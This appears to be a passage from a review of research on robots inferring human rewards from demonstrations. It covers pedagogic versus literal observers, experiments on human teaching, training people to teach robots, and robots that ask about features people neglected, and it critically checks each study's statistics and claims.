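In Milli and Dragan's pavement example, people who aren't teaching walk on the grass half the time if it is allowed, and otherwise keep to the pavement. If both cases are equally likely beforehand, a literal observer who sees someone on the pavement gives "allowed" a probability of 1/3, and one who sees someone on the grass gives it a probability of 1. When grass is allowed, a teacher with $\alpha = 1$ weights the routes by these probabilities, and so walks on the grass three quarters of the time.

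Ho and colleagues tested the model in two experiments, each with 60 people. In the first, participants moved to one of three possible goals on a small grid. Half earned money for reaching the goal, and the other half, the teachers, earned money based on how well a partner would do after watching them. Suppose the goal is at the upper right and another possible goal is at the lower right. Going right first fits both goals, so a teacher should go up first. On three such trials, teachers took the more informative path 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 for the other group ($p < 0.001$). Teachers also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, which the model hadn't predicted.

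In the second experiment, participants crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles to reach a goal. Each colour was either safe, worth 0 points, or dangerous, worth $-2$, which gives eight possible reward functions. Participants knew which colours were safe, and those in the showing group also earned the points that an observer would later score on a different grid. The showing group visited a greater variety of safe colours and stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones. They also revisited tiles an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the other group. The two groups won about the same number of points themselves ($p = 0.80$). Participants lost no points by taking detours over safe tiles, so the experiment doesn't show how much people would sacrifice to teach.

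The demonstrations also helped an ordinary IRL algorithm with no model of teaching. It searched for the continuous feature weights that made the behaviour most likely, and the weights it found were closer to the true ones when people had been showing. Ho and colleagues made the algorithm's task somewhat easier by preventing it from giving any coloured tile a positive reward.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, measured how much teaching helps human observers. They showed the 464 recorded demonstrations to new participants, who judged whether each colour was safe. Some participants were told that the demonstrator was trying to teach them, whether or not this was true. Most of the gain came from the demonstrator's behaviour, and little came from the observer's belief that the demonstrator was teaching. Watching someone who really had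 been teaching multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, while believing that the demonstrator was teaching multiplied them by only 1.14. For an observer who would otherwise be right 75 per cent of the time, these factors would raise accuracy to about 82 and 77 per cent respectively.

### Should a robot assume that it is being taught?

Milli and Dragan ask which mistake is worse, interpreting a teacher literally or interpreting ordinary behaviour as teaching. They call people who teach, and robots that expect teaching, "pedagogic". Person and robot share a payoff, such as the accuracy of the robot's inference. Let $U_{pr}$ be this payoff, where $p$ is 1 for a teaching person and 0 for a literal one, and $r$ is 1 for the robot that responds best to a teaching person and 0 for the robot that responds best to a literal one. The theorem is

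$$U_{11} \ge U_{10} \ge U_{00} \ge U_{01}.$$

The two outer inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to its own type of person. The middle one follows from Milli and Dragan's assumption that a person who tries to teach the literal robot does at least as well with it as one who doesn't. A teacher-aware robot with a literal person therefore never does better than a literal robot with a teaching person. The inequalities allow the two pairs to tie, although Milli and Dragan say the first always does worse.

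In the pavement example, with the $\alpha = 1$ teacher, the expected log losses are:

| Person | Robot | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Teacher-aware | 0.313 |
| Teaching | Literal | 0.340 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.477 |
| Literal | Teacher-aware | 0.514 |

These losses have the same order as in the theorem. But designers can choose the robot and not the person, so they need to compare the two robots with the same person. Here, the teacher-aware robot's loss is 0.027 lower than the other robot's if the person is teaching and 0.037 higher if not. It is therefore the better choice only if at least 57 per cent of people teach. The theorem doesn't determine this threshold, because payoffs of 10, 1, 1 and 0.9 would also fit the theorem's ordering but would make the teacher-aware robot the better choice even if teachers were rare.

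The risk grows with the quality of the teacher that the robot expects. A perfect teacher always walks on the grass when it is allowed, so a robot that expects one is certain that grass is forbidden when it sees someone on the pavement. This robot gains 0.203 over the literal robot if the person is such a teacher, but its expected loss is infinite if the person is literal.

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment. Their model of a teacher came from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*. This teacher maximises the task reward plus a bonus for raising the literal robot's belief in the true reward function, so it will take a detour that lowers the task reward if the detour teaches the robot enough. Each robot guessed the most probable of the eight reward functions. As the theorem predicts, the teacher-aware robot with literal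 people did significantly worse than the literal robot with teaching people. But even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the teacher-aware robot, though this difference wasn't significant. With simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the teacher-aware robot did better, so the problem was that real teachers differed from the model.

One difference is that some people in the teaching group may not have taught. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70 per cent of that group, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of the literal group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the teacher-aware robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, and the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because the teacher-aware robot would still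 have been more accurate than the literal one. Real teachers must also differ from the model in other ways that reduce the teacher-aware robot's accuracy more than the literal robot's.

A model that mixed literal and teaching behaviour predicted the teachers' actions far better than a model of either alone, but the robot inferred rewards no more accurately when it used the mixture. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict behaviour better and still lead to worse inferences. In their numerical example, the better predictor assigns the true parameters a joint probability of 1/8, and the worse one assigns them 4/27 (they print 8/81, an arithmetical slip that would contradict the claim).

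However, the example depends on a wrong prior, because the learner treats the two parameter values as equally likely when one is twice as common as the other in the data. The better predictor matches the data exactly, so with the correct prior no other model could have a lower log loss. The general point still holds when both models are imperfect. A model can predict behaviour much more accurately by capturing habits unrelated to the reward, such as how long people dawdle, and still be wrong about the few actions that distinguish one reward from another.

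For these data, the literal robot is the safer choice because it already benefits from good teaching and loses less when people don't teach as the model expects. Designers still develop teacher-aware robots. For example, the robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) assumes that people choose actions both to advance their goal and to get more useful help from it.

### Training the teacher

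Milli and Dragan suggest that if a simple robot benefits from good teaching, designers can try to improve the teachers instead of the robot. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) trained novices to rate a robot arm's movements. Participants used a slider to give a reward to each of eight combinations of a position and a movement. The robot then learned from these ratings by ordinary reinforcement learning, so the study tests human teaching but not IRL.

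Ten people trained with a second slider that displayed the ideal reward, and ten practised without it. The exercises varied one thing at a time, such as the distance from the target or the size of the movement. On the skill used in training, reaching a point, the guided group's rating errors fell by 83 per cent and the robot's path error by 89 per cent ($p = 0.013$). The unguided group didn't improve significantly.

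Sun and colleagues also tested a new skill, reaching a line, for which nobody had received guidance. The guided group's rating errors fell by 64 per cent. The robot's path error fell by 70 per cent, which the paper's summary presents as an effect of the training, but this change wasn't significant ($p = 0.27$). The $p$-values for the ratings are as low as $10^{-13}$, which a Wilcoxon test on ten people cannot produce, so the analysis probably counted each rating as an independent observation.

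The ideal rewards came from a formula that penalises distance from the target and large movements. Counterintuitively, a movement that reaches the target in one go can get the lowest possible reward because it is so large, and the direction of a movement doesn't matter. Some of the novices' "errors" may therefore have been reasonable opinions about how a robot should move. This kind of training requires a task whose reward the designers already know. Since IRL is meant for tasks whose reward they don't know, the training's value for IRL depends on whether the skill transfers to those tasks.

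*Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) provides stronger evidence of transfer. It reports a study of twenty novices that used augmented reality to guide demonstrations. After the guidance ended, robots taught by trained people had higher success rates than robots taught by untrained people, by 63 percentage points in moving blocks and 55 in a longer task. Two months later, without a refresher, the advantage was 24 points in a new obstacle-avoidance task and 39 points in handling unfamiliar fruit. The paper's simulations suggest why training matters even for people who can already do the task. Every simulated demonstration succeeded, but differences in path, timing and angle of contact lowered the robot's success rate by 70 points on average.

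### Asking about neglected features

Even a careful teacher may find it hard to attend to everything at once. Suppose someone guides a robot arm that is carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop. They concentrate on keeping the cup upright, and the distance to the laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, point out that the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't attending to it. They replace the single rationality coefficient with one for each feature:

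$$P(\xi \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i \theta_i \phi_i(\xi)\Big).$$

As with the driver who underestimates closeness, the behaviour depends only on the products $\beta_i \theta_i$.

Their method looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. It compares each feature's variance with its variance in simulations where the demonstrator either pursues that feature or ignores it, and a language model helps rule out features irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. When it learns from the combined data, it gives the named feature a low $\beta_i$ in the original demonstrations and a high one in the new ones, and does the reverse for the other features.

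A simplified calculation shows why the separate values of $\beta$ matter. Suppose the cup and the laptop both have a true weight of 1. In suitable units, each feature averages 5 across demonstrations in which the person attends to it and 0 across the others, and the learner estimates its weight by dividing its average by an assumed $\beta$ of 5. The person attends only to the cup in the ten original demonstrations and only to the laptop in three new ones. If the learner pools all thirteen, it estimates weights of 0.77 for the cup and 0.23 for the laptop. With separate values of $\beta$, it estimates the cup's weight from the original demonstrations and the laptop's from the new ones, and gets both right. If the person didn't care about the laptop, the laptop feature would average 0 in the new demonstrations too, and the learner would correctly estimate its weight as 0.

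Merker and colleagues tested the idea with 12 people who guided a real robot arm. Everyone knew that the robot should keep the mug upright, low over the table, and away from electronics and people. Each person tried three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first performed the task as it had learned it so far, and in the third, it named the neglected feature. The outcome was the change in the quality of the robot's behaviour, as a share of the full range from worst to best.

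| Request | Change, method as designed | Separate $\beta$ values used? |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.018 | No |
| Robot performs the task first | −0.016 | No |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 | Yes |

The advantage of naming the feature was significant ($p < 0.001$), but the learner used separate values of $\beta$ only in that condition. Without them, the change after naming the feature was −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When the learner used them in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The improvement therefore depended on how the learner weighted the demonstrations, and there is little evidence that the demonstrations were better. The explanation does justify the weighting, however, because the robot knows which feature it asked the person to focus on. After watching the robot perform the task, people often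 misidentified the feature it had neglected.

When the robot named a feature, people became less consistent about the features it hadn't mentioned, as the method assumes. But they also differed more from each other on the named feature. Some took "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop" as a request to stay as far away as possible, and others as a request to demonstrate a safe working distance, which brought them closer than before. The explanations didn't significantly reduce the effort people reported, and only five of the 12 preferred them.

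The study did not test the first half of the method on people. The original demonstrations were the same for everyone, and the robot always named the right feature, so the experiment doesn't show whether the robot could have detected what a particular person had neglected.

### Telling error, inattention and teaching apart

A learner with a single rationality coefficient can mistake teaching for carelessness. Ho and colleagues fitted the ordinary Boltzmann model to both groups in the coloured-tile experiment. When only orange tiles were dangerous, the best-fitting $\beta$ was 50 for people doing the task and about 3 for people showing it. The teachers' value was lower because the model can only treat their loops and detours as errors.

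Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, tested whether the teachers were simply more random. They compared the Boltzmann model with a larger one that adds a motive to inform an observer. The addition didn't significantly improve the fit for people who were doing the task ($p = 0.15$), but it did for people who were demonstrating it ($p < 10^{-39}$). They also tried an observer model that infers both the reward and whether the demonstrator is teaching. It learned more from the teachers than from the people doing the task, and gave a higher probability to teaching when people were teaching. Inferring whether someone is teaching is more cautious than assuming it, although Milli and Dragan's results with mixed models suggest that it may not be enough.

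The three explanations can lead to very different conclusions from the same data. Suppose a robot sees the coffee cup pass the laptop at ten different distances. If it treats the variation as random error and lowers a single $\beta$, it becomes less certain about everything, including how much the person cares about keeping the cup upright. If it suspects uneven attention, it becomes uncertain only about the laptop and can ask about it. If it assumes that the person is teaching, it may conclude that they varied the distance on purpose to show that it doesn't matter, as people in the tile game walked over safe colours to show that those colours were safe. If it is wrong, it would confidently carry coffee close to the laptop.
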